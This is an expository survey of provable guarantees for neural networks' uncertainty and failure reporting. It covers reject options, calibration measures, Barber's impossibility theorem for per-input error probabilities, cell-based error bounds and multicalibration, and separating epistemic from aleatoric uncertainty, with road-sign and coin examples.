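# Provable guarantees that a neural network can report its own uncertainty and failures

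## What it means to certify that a network knows its limits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers set by fitting the function to examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return one answer from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, and the answer itself does not show whether it is wrong. Anyone using such a network in a car or a clinic would also want a signal that warns when the answer is likely to be wrong. The signal might be a percentage, a refusal to answer, or a list of several possible answers. Certifying the signal means proving a theorem about it under stated assumptions, whereas testing alone shows only that it did well on the inputs tested.

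The idea of a classifier that knows its limits is older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow, who in 1957 studied pattern recognition with a reject option, meaning the option to refuse an input. Chow's rule refuses an input whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point to further papers from 1970 by Chow and by Hellman. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, wanted a drone to "know when it doesn't know". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) then reported that the confidences of modern networks do not match their true chances of being right, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the reject option to deep networks with a target error rate. Meinke and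 Hein (2019) added the word "provably" in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, whose theorem concerns low confidence far from the training data.

### From scores to a failure region

Take a classifier for road signs with 10 classes: stop, give way, a few speed limits and so on. For each image the network computes ten numbers z₁ to z₁₀, called logits, one per class, and its answer is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

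p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The largest of the ten is usually taken as the model's confidence score, the probability it assigns to its answer being right. If the logit is 6 for "stop", 3 for "give way" and 0 for the other eight, the confidence in "stop" is 403/(403 + 20 + 8), about 0.93. Doubling every logit leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence above 0.99. Softmax turns any logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, but this doesn't guarantee that answers given with confidence 0.93 are right 93% of the time. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time.

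Engineers fit the network's weights to training data, which here are correctly labelled images. A network can score well on those images by memorising them, so engineers keep other labelled images out of training. The held-out examples used to set or check a guarantee are called a calibration set. The road-sign classifier misclassifies 500 of 10,000 held-out images, or 5%.

Those 500 images are a sample from the failure region, the set of all inputs on which the network's output is wrong or breaks a written requirement. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the task of a reject option in nearly these terms. The trained predictor h approximates a true relation h* between inputs and labels, and a "rejector" has to find the inputs where h and h* differ. A perfect rejector would measure the distance between h*(x) and h(x) at each input x, but that requires computing h*, which would make h unnecessary.

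The error rate is much less informative than the failure region. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it as the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs where the network errs. They call the probabilities of inputs in use the operational profile, a term from software engineering. The error rate doesn't show where the failure region lies, which is what a warning has to convey. It can also rise when the network has not changed. When there is snow on the signs, for example, inputs that were always in the failure region but used to be rare become more common. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs met in use.

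### One phrase, four claims

A reporter is whatever produces the warning. Let w(x) = 1 if it warns on input x and w(x) = 0 if it does not. Let f(x) be the network's answer, and let X and Y be a random image and its correct label. "The network knows when it is wrong" could mean any of the following.

1. For every input x in a set S: if f(x) is wrong, then w(x) = 1.
2. On average over a source of inputs: P(f(X) ≠ Y and w(X) = 0) ≤ ε.
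3. For each group G on a list: P(f(X) ≠ Y and w(X) = 0, given that X is in G) ≤ ε.
4. For each single input x: P(f(X) ≠ Y and w(X) = 0, given that X = x) ≤ ε.

The average claim can be much weaker than the group claim. If the reporter never warns, the average claim holds on the 10,000 held-out images with ε = 5%. It would still hold if exactly 500 of those images showed fog and the network got all 500 wrong and everything else right.

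Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the drop in their blood pressure. If the ranges only have to be right 95% of the time on average, they can be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to bring the average up to 95%. A patient would want the 95% guarantee to hold for almost every individual. Barber and colleagues describe an intermediate guarantee that holds for every subgroup above a stated size, such as a tenth of all patients. Another intermediate version fixes the groups in advance, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it perhaps the simplest way to relax the requirement that the guarantee hold for each individual input.

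The single-input claim resembles the every-input claim but involves chance. The every-input claim assumes that each member of S has a definite right answer, and it allows no exceptions. The single-input claim allows for images whose label is itself uncertain, such as a sign so dirty that two careful people would disagree about it. In Barber and colleagues' version, the probability is also taken over the random draw of the training data. A driver approaching a particular sign would want one of these two claims, but the average claim is the easiest to support with held-out data. The phrase "right 95% of the time" is vague enough to describe any of the four claims.

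Even a claim about the average error rate can mislead if it covers all inputs, because someone deciding whether to trust an answer without a warning needs to know how often such answers are wrong. Suppose a reporter warns on 9,000 of 10,000 images, and 50 of the other 1,000 answers are wrong. Then 0.5% of all images get a wrong answer without a warning, but 5% of the answers without a warning are wrong.

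### What a proof needs

A worst-case guarantee is a statement proved for every input in a stated set. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form: if an input x lies in a set D_in, then the network's output f(x) lies in a set D_out. The proof needs no test data. Because the weights are known, a program can in principle analyze the network's arithmetic to find the set of all outputs reachable from D_in, or at least a larger set that contains it.

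The proof does need a specification, a precise statement of correct behaviour. A common one starts from a single photograph of a stop sign, takes D_in to be all images in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a set amount, and requires the answer "stop" for all of them. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, lists this property, called local robustness, alongside input-output rules for ACAS Xu, a family of networks meant to prevent mid-air collisions of unmanned aircraft. Nobody knows how to write the ideal specification, "answer stop on every picture of a stop sign", because no known formula picks out those pictures from all possible arrays of pixels. More generally, according to the NSF report, semantic properties typically have no analytical form. However, a specification can concern the signal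 instead of the answer. For example, a program can try to prove that the confidence stays below 20% on every image in a given set, and this specification doesn't include a right answer.

A statistical guarantee is a statement about error rates over inputs drawn from a stated source, itself true with a stated probability. Bensalem and colleagues write it as

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the error rate one is willing to tolerate and δ is the risk that the sample was misleading. The road-sign numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose the 10,000 images are independent draws from the traffic the network will meet, and nobody used them in building the network. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples strays from the true mean, then puts the true error rate below 6.3%, with δ = 5%. The calculation uses no fact about road signs or about the network.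 Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free: it is true whatever the data distribution, provided the samples come as assumed. Nor does the size of the network matter, or whether anyone outside the company can see its weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) names these as the attractions of the statistical route, and locates its weakness in the way the samples come about.

That weakness is serious. If the images come from summer and the car drives in winter, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the conditions the car is driving in. Even perfect sampling can miss rare failures. A fault that affects one image in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10,000. Bensalem and colleagues still favour statistical guarantees because they consider deterministic ones, which rule out failure altogether, infeasible in practice given the uncertainty of real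 environments. That seems right for a whole car on a real road, but it is less convincing for a narrow set of inputs, such as the images close to one photograph, because a guarantee about that set doesn't depend on the environment.

Some writers would not call statistical guarantees "certified". In its argument about networks that solve constraint puzzles, *Position* (2026) treats accuracy as a property of a distribution and certification as a property that each output must have. This is a reasonable demand for puzzles, since a conventional solver can produce answers that are correct by construction. There is no such solver for road signs, but a guarantee about the error rate can still be proved. The distinction is still sound, because the 6.3% figure applies to the source of images and not to the particular sign in front of the car.

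### Who or what does the reporting

The warning can come from the network's own output, as a softmax confidence, an extra class that means "don't know", or, from a language model, a sentence about how sure it is. It can also come from a monitor, a separate program that runs alongside the network. Or an outsider can publish the result of their own proof or test before the network goes into use.

Hendrickx and colleagues classify the rejectors that work during use by how data flows through them. An integrated rejector is part of the same model as the predictor. A dependent rejector bases its decision on the predictor's output. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, using the input alone. An engineer can attach a separated rejector to any network, but it usually doesn't account for that network's particular mistakes. All three types face a difficulty because, as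 the NSF report notes about run-time monitoring, nobody has the right answer while the system is running. An outsider with labelled data does have it. An outsider is also useful because the operator might be dishonest. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen inputs or groups of users, and so deny them service while appearing cautious, without reducing overall accuracy much.

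Roboticists often call a monitor "introspection". Daftry and colleagues flew a drone through a forest using images from one forward-facing camera. A second model used the same video to score, from 0 to 1, how unreliable the vision system was likely to be. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and made emergency manoeuvres. The second model had learned from the vision system's past failures, but in flight it used only the video. Daftry and colleagues consider this a strength because the method then works with any vision system. *IVOA* (2019), on obstacle avoidance, also has an "introspection model" that needs no information about the system it monitors.

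Strictly, a model introspects when its internal state causes its report about that state, and the model does not infer the report from the input or its earlier outputs. Researchers who study language models disagree about how much more a definition should require.

- Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the report be accurate, that it would change if the state changed, and that the influence not pass through text the model has already produced. Lindsey also wants the model to have registered the state internally before or while reporting it.
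- In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan settle for an accurate report with a causal link to the state.
- Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find that too lax. Someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them in their sleep, and announces a fever would qualify. They ask for a process more reliable than any that a third party could run at the same computational cost or less.
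- Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider even privileged access insufficient. A model that classifies the sentiment of a text also reads off its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection.

A monitor that reads the camera image does not meet the strict definition, and neither does an outside proof, because neither is the network's report on itself. Only the network's own output could qualify. A softmax score is a doubtful case, because the network's internal state produces it but it describes the road sign rather than that state. The definition does not settle which source to trust, since a monitor that uses only the image can have a proven guarantee and an introspective report can lack one.

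### Two reporters with flawless guarantees

A reporter that always abstains, meaning it declines to answer every input, satisfies all four claims with ε = 0. It warns on all 10,000 road signs, so no mistake passes without a warning. This holds in fog and in sunshine, and it requires no data and no assumptions about the source. Bensalem and colleagues mention the same extreme, noting that a network is safe but performs badly under a monitor so restrictive that every input triggers a warning.

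A reporter could let every answer through and label each one "95% sure". Of the 10,000 answers, 9,500 are right, so its calibration on these images is perfect, but the driver cannot tell the 500 wrong answers from the rest. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes more generally that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequencies is calibrated. Such a reporter can even score better than a more informative one when calibration is measured on a sample. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that on the calibration measures known before their own, replacing all of a predictor's scores with their average never increases the measured error.

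A guarantee therefore needs a usefulness condition as well as a safety condition, and the right usefulness condition depends on the signal. For abstention, it is the answer rate, the fraction of inputs that the model answers, which is zero for the reporter that always abstains. For a confidence score, wrong answers should tend to get lower scores than right ones, and a constant score of 95% fails this condition completely. For a set of answers, the safety condition is coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer. A list of all ten signs has 100% coverage, so the usefulness condition must take the size of the set into account.

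*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* includes both conditions in its problem statement. The user sets the maximum error rate among answered inputs and the acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. The best classifier is the one that answers the most inputs while staying within that error rate. The guarantee covers the error rate, but how many road signs the classifier still answers depends on how well its scores separate the 500 bad answers from the 9,500 good ones.

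## Calibration, and why the error rate on a single input cannot be certified

Write c(x) for a network's confidence score on input x. In symbols, a calibrated network satisfies, for every score p that it gives,

P(f(X) = Y, given that c(X) = p) = p

No real network meets this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the score and the actual chance of being right at that score:

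ECE = E | P(f(X) = Y, given c(X)) − c(X) |

In a finite sample, few answers have exactly the same score. Researchers therefore usually estimate calibration error by grouping answers with similar scores into bands, finding the gap between the average score and the fraction of correct answers in each band, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the other 87.

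| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Fraction settled | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to an ECE of 0.513, which is terrible. The scores still had some value for ranking, since a randomly chosen settled conjecture had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsettled one about 71% of the time. This figure, called the AUROC, is 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect ranking. The model listed only problems it rated at 50% or more, so the experiment did not test its lower scores.

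Other models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 language models and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, and was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some of the error may arise when a model puts its confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence.

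The image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer ones are underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on a calibration set, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 without changing its answers. Under distribution shift, however, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. On the most heavily corrupted images, it raised the ECE of another new network, EVA, by 0.034.

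### Proving that the calibration error is small

All these figures are measurements, and the banded estimate is hard to turn into a proof because errors within a band can cancel. Suppose one band holds 50 answers with score 0.81, all of them right, and 50 answers with score 0.89, of which 70% are right. The average score and the fraction right are both 0.85, so the band contributes nothing to the ECE, even though both scores are off by 0.19. Narrower bands would separate the two scores, but they need more data, and a softmax score can take so many values that errors could still cancel within each band.

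*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on procedures that guarantee a low ECE whatever the data distribution. If such a procedure uses n examples to produce a score and outcomes are noisy, the score must usually take at most n² different values on most inputs. Temperature scaling produces a continuous score, so it can't have such a guarantee. Rounding the score to 20 levels makes a guarantee possible but makes the signal coarser.

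Another option is to replace ECE with a different measure, such as the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which we can estimate from held-out data. Rossellini and colleagues show that this distance can be tiny for a forecast that leads to terrible decisions. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a forecaster says 74% whenever it is going to happen and 76% whenever it isn't. These forecasts are within one percentage point of a constant 75% forecast, which is perfectly calibrated. But someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least 75% will act only when the event isn't going to happen.

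Their own proposal, Cutoff Calibration Error, looks at every interval of scores and takes the largest total discrepancy between scores and outcomes. If it is small, then acting above a threshold is nearly as good as any rule that acts more readily at higher scores. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate from n examples is off by at most

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

For 10,000 road signs and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.22, which is too loose to be very useful. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1.26 million labelled images. The constant 20 comes from a general proof and is probably pessimistic. Newer measures include rankECE, from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026). *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) gives another, which protects users with any decision rule and needs close to the fewest possible samples.

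### The error probability of one input

Even a proof of perfect calibration would not establish the chance of error on a single image. Suppose the road-sign network gives 1,000 images a score of 0.9. Each answer might have a 10% chance of being wrong, or 900 images might be clear and certain to be read correctly while the other 100 have snow on the sign and are certain to be misread. The network would be calibrated in either case, and the driver would see "90%" for every image.

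The number the driver wants is the pointwise error probability, the chance that the answer is wrong given this exact input:

η(x) = P(Y ≠ f(X), given that X = x)

In the workshop talk *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, Sammut (2025) treats this function as the implicit target of all failure detection. Calibration fixes only the average of η, which is 1 − p over all inputs with score p. This limits how many inputs can have a high error probability. Among inputs with a score of 0.99, at most 2% can have an error probability of 50% or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%. But calibration doesn't identify those inputs, and any particular input with that score could have η = 1.

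Some theorems about individual inputs cannot be used in practice because they require knowing the correct answer. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, consider the softmax probability of the correct class. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the network's answer is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the answer is wrong. Because the correct class is unknown when the network is in use, they trained a second network to estimate this probability. The estimate separated right from wrong answers better than the first network's highest softmax probability did, but the guarantee does not hold for an estimate.

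### Barber's theorem

One might settle for an interval instead of an exact value, such as "the error probability for this image is between 3% and 6%". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a limit on such intervals. The theorem is about the probability of any yes-or-no label, and Sammut applies it to the label "the network's answer is wrong". It has these premises:

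1. The n labelled examples and the new input are independent draws from the same source.
2. A procedure uses the examples to give every input x an interval, which is meant to contain η(x).
3. The interval contains η(X) with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the source is.
4. No exact input has a positive probability of turning up, so no input ever repeats.

The expected width of the interval therefore has a lower bound that depends on α and on how η varies across inputs, but not on the number of examples n. For example, if every input has the same error probability, the expected width at 95% confidence is at least 0.1 when that probability is 1%, 0.5 when it is 5%, and 0.875 when it is 20%.

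The third premise is weaker than it may look. The interval only has to be right on average over new inputs, and it may miss η(x) every time for some particular x. Asking for the right coverage at every x, as Sammut does, makes the task harder. (A matching impossibility holds for sets of answers that must be reliable at each exact input.)

Very different sources can produce data that look the same. In one source, every image might have a 5% error probability. In another, 10% of images might have a 50% error probability and the rest a 0% error probability, with no pattern that identifies the error-prone images. A sample from either source is a list of distinct images, about 5% of them marked "wrong", so nobody can tell which source it came from. Many labelled copies of one image would reveal that image's error probability, but no image appears twice.

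A valid interval has to work for both sources. For the second source, a procedure with 95% coverage can miss on at most half of the bad images, so its intervals must include 50% on at least half of them. Since the procedure can't distinguish the bad images from the others, its intervals must include 50% about that often on all images, even when the data come from the first source, where the right answer is 5% everywhere. Barber's proof applies this argument to every way the error probabilities can average 5%, which gives the expected width of 0.5.

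Strictly speaking, the fourth premise is false for digital cameras, because there are only finitely many arrays of pixels. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) covers this case. It shows that the width can shrink towards zero only if far fewer than n² distinct inputs make up most of what the network sees. The threshold is n² because a sample of n starts to contain repeats when there are about n² equally likely inputs. For 10,000 held-out images the threshold is 100 million, so a car's camera would have to keep producing the same few million frames, pixel for pixel. The paper also shows that knowing the distribution of inputs exactly does not improve the bound, so even unlimited unlabelled video would not help.

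Barber's lower bound leaves one real gap. It is zero when every label is certain, as with most road signs, because η(x) is then always 0 or 1. Barber constructs intervals whose width approaches the bound, provided that some learning algorithm can estimate η accurately given enough data. When labels are certain, such an algorithm must learn which inputs the network gets wrong. If we had one for a yes-or-no classifier, we could reverse the classifier's wrong answers and would hardly need the intervals.

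### Can smoothness rescue the single input?

The scattered bad images in this argument are strange, because two photographs that differ in one pixel should have similar error probabilities. If they do, labelled neighbours of an image could be used in place of labelled copies of it. Statisticians have long built intervals this way for functions with a known degree of smoothness. The intervals shrink with more data, although very slowly for inputs with many dimensions.

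Sammut's objection is that η is generally not smooth, even when the data distribution is. Suppose each input is a single number x, labelled 0 or 1, and both labels are equally common. Inputs with label 0 follow a bell curve centred on −1, and those with label 1 follow a bell curve centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier switches from answering 0 to answering 1 at x = 0, but ours switches at x = 0.5, where the probability of label 1 is about 73%. Our classifier's error rate therefore drops abruptly at 0.5, from about 73% just below it, where the classifier answers 0, to about 27% just above it, where it answers 1.

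If label 1 has probability q at the decision boundary, the error probability η jumps there from q to 1 − q unless q = 1/2. Sammut proves that q = 1/2 only when the classifier's boundary coincides with that of the best possible classifier. Assuming that η is smooth therefore means assuming that the network has already found the ideal boundary.

This rules out smoothness of η, but the jump isn't a problem if we instead assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. We can then build an interval for that probability, run the network to find which side of its boundary the input lies on, and convert the interval into one for η.

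The bigger problem is that someone has to specify the degree of smoothness. According to Lee and Barber, intervals of the optimal width are achievable only when it is known. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* (2026) bounds class probabilities by pooling nearby examples, and its bounds are sound only if the size of the neighbourhood suits the smoothness of the data. Such a guarantee is no longer distribution-free, and nobody knows the right degree of smoothness for photographs.

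### Settling for the error rate of a cell

What remains possible without such assumptions is to certify an average over many inputs. Divide all possible inputs into finitely many cells, using data that will play no part in the calibration set. Then count the N calibration examples that fall into a cell and the fraction of them that the network gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the cell's true error rate lies within

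√( ln(2/α) / (2N) )

of that fraction, with probability at least 1 − α. At 95% confidence, 400 examples in the cell give a margin of 6.8 percentage points and 100 examples give 13.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. These are margins for one cell at a time. If all the intervals for 20 cells must hold together with 95% confidence, one can divide α by 20, and the margin for 400 examples grows to 9.1 points.

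One way to choose cells is to group inputs into bands by confidence score. ChatGPT rated eight conjectures at 80–89%. Even if those eight had been independent draws from some source of conjectures, the margin would be 48 points.

Sammut forms cells from the whole softmax output. The method sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, so that the cell doesn't depend on which class is most likely, and then fits a clustering model to the sorted lists. One cell might contain images where a single class dominates, and another might contain images where two classes are nearly tied. On ImageNet, with a Vision Transformer that is wrong about 20% of the time, one example cell had an error rate between 0 and 1.3%, and another between 38.8% and 84.6%. The difference is useful, but the second interval is 46 points wide, which at 95% confidence corresponds to only about 35 calibration images.

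Sammut's detector flags a cell whenever the upper end of its interval reaches a chosen threshold τ. If the cell's true error rate is at least τ, the detector flags it with probability at least 1 − α. The false alarm rate has no such guarantee. A cell without calibration examples gets the interval from 0 to 1, so the detector always flags it.

Sammut compared the method with Doctor, ODIN and Rel-U, three detectors that have no guarantee. The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

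| Data and network | Sammut | Doctor | ODIN | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny-16 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base-16 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 82.9 |

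The guarantee reduces detection performance only slightly, since the method trails Doctor in every row but never by more than two points. But a snowy sign can share a cell with hundreds of easy ones, and it is then assigned their low error rate. Smaller cells would help, but they hold fewer calibration examples, so their intervals are wider. As cells shrink to a single input, the task becomes the one that Barber's theorem proves impossible.

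### Calibration over many overlapping groups

An engineer may care about fog, night driving and speed-limit signs, and one image can belong to all three groups. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error by computing the ECE for each group, multiplying it by the group's share of all inputs, and taking the largest result.

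If the list of groups is short and fixed, one can split the inputs into cells according to which groups they belong to, and calibrate within each cell. This soon becomes impractical, because ten groups give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells and twenty give up to about a million. With better algorithms, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Ordinary calibration needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach an error of ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ once the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 1% takes 10,000 examples for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration.

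This guarantee does little for small groups. The measure multiplies each group's error by its share of inputs, so a group that makes up 1% of inputs contributes at most 1%, however bad its scores are. A guarantee with ε = 1% therefore places no limit on that group's error. Limiting the group's own calibration error to 5 percentage points would require ε = 0.05%, which makes 1/ε³ eight billion.

Multicalibration also bears on whether a separate monitor can predict a network's errors better than the network itself can. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study networks that give a probability p for a yes-or-no event. The squared error of this forecast is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If p is correct, the expected error is p(1 − p), so every forecast implies an estimate of its own error. Gollakota and colleagues ask when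 a second model, trained to predict the error, can beat that estimate.

Suppose a network assigns an event probability 0.9 on snowy images, but the event happens in only 70% of them. The network's own estimate of its squared error is 0.09, while the true average is 0.25. A monitor that detects this gap has found a group where the network is miscalibrated, and an engineer can then lower the score on that group to 0.7. The network's own estimate becomes 0.21, which is correct, so the monitor no longer has an advantage on those images. Gollakota and colleagues prove that any monitor that beats the network's own estimate yields a violation of multicalibration. They also prove the converse, except for forecasts near 50%, where the squared error is about 0.25 whatever the outcome. In their experiments, monitors improved more on the network's own estimate when the network had a larger multicalibration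 error.

This weakens the case for attaching a failure predictor to a finished classifier, as Corbière and colleagues do. For yes-or-no classifiers at least, a predictor that works well is evidence that the classifier's own probabilities needed fixing. The exception is a monitor with information that the network never had. For example, a hospital that uses a network to read X-rays may also have the patient's history and a doctor's notes, and a monitor that uses them can recognise errors that recalibrating on the X-rays alone would not reveal.

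## Telling a model's ignorance apart from noise in the data

Extra information helps a monitor only if the network is uncertain because of something it hasn't learned. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfect predictor, because the outcome itself varies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network hasn't learned, and more data or a better model could remove it. A road-sign network might give "stop" a probability of 50% because careful people split evenly over what a dirty sign says, or because the network never learned to read signs under snow. A human driver could take over and read the snowy sign, but would do no better than the network on the dirty one.

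### Two worlds of coins

Suppose a model predicts flips of many different coins. In world A, every coin is fair. In world B, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and the model can't tell which are which. A forecast of 50% heads for every coin is calibrated in both worlds, but only in world B could someone improve on it by checking both sides of each coin.

If the model always answers "heads", it is wrong half the time in either world. In world B, its failure region is a fixed set of coins, the ones that always land tails. World A has no such set, because a coin that landed tails may land heads next time. Reporting failure regions therefore requires the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the 50% forecast doesn't show how large that part is.

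Training on one flip per coin can't reveal it either. In both worlds each flip has a 50% chance of heads, independently of the others, so any particular sequence of n results has probability (1/2)ⁿ. No learning algorithm can tell the worlds apart from data that look the same in both, however many coins there are. Two flips of each coin make the difference visible:

| Result of two flips | World A | World B |
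|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If two flips of even one coin differ, world B is ruled out. If both flips match for each of ten coins, world A becomes hard to believe, since the chance of that in world A is 1 in 1,024. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of example with X-rays of injured bones, where the second flip is a second doctor's opinion on whether the patient needs a cast.

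### Why a loss function doesn't reward honesty about ignorance

Engineers train a network by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the observed label. This works well for ordinary probabilities because, if a coin lands heads with probability p, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is p. Some methods, including evidential deep learning, try to extend the idea to networks that output a distribution Q over possible probabilities. Q could put all its weight on 50% (correct in world A) or half on 0% and half on 100% (correct in world B). The loss L(Q, y) compares Q with a single observed label y.

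Let m be the average probability of heads. The expected loss from reporting Q is

m · L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) · L(Q, tails)

This loss depends on the world only through m, which is 1/2 in both world A and world B. Any report that minimises the loss in one world therefore also minimises it in the other, so no loss of this form can make the truthful report the single best one in each.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed the losses used in practice. They required the reported uncertainty to shrink on average as data accumulate, and Q to end up with all its weight on the true probability. Many of these losses average an ordinary loss, such as squared error, over Q. Spreading Q out never lowers such a loss, so the minimising Q has complete certainty after any number of flips. The usual remedy is to add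 a penalty on concentrated reports, with weight λ. They proved that this fails if λ is below one bound, because the minimising Q still has complete certainty, and also if λ is above another, because Q never converges to the true probability. There may be a gap between the two bounds.

They also simulated repeated flips of one fair coin, measuring uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform Q). After ten flips, the reported uncertainty was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and nearly 9.96 with λ = 10. After 100,000 flips, it was still 4.9 with λ = 10, compared with 1.6 with λ = 0.1. The engineer's choice of λ largely determines how ignorant the model appears.

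The same three researchers sought a general impossibility theorem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). It states that under either of two conditions, truthful reporting can't always minimise the loss, even tied with other reports. One case, which covers continuous losses that are lower whenever Q gives the observed label a higher average probability, seems too strong as stated. For yes-or-no labels, the squared error of Q's average is such a loss, and truthful reporting does minimise it. But every other report with the same average minimises it too, so the practical conclusion still holds.

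Bengs and colleagues infer that learning epistemic uncertainty appears to require a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any data arrive. Their argument concerns belief about one fixed probability, such as the bias of a single coin. The question about the two worlds is instead how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model treats alike. That variation is a fact about the world, and it can be measured without a prior by collecting repeated labels for the same input.

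### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question. When it predicts the second answer, it may look at the first. A model that already knows the right probabilities gains nothing from looking, so the amount by which its prediction changes measures its ignorance. For an answer y they compute

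V(y) = p(y) · ( p(y, given that the first answer was y) − p(y) )

In world A, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In world B, the first flip determines the second, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This value is the squared distance between the 50% forecast and the true probability, which is 0 or 1.
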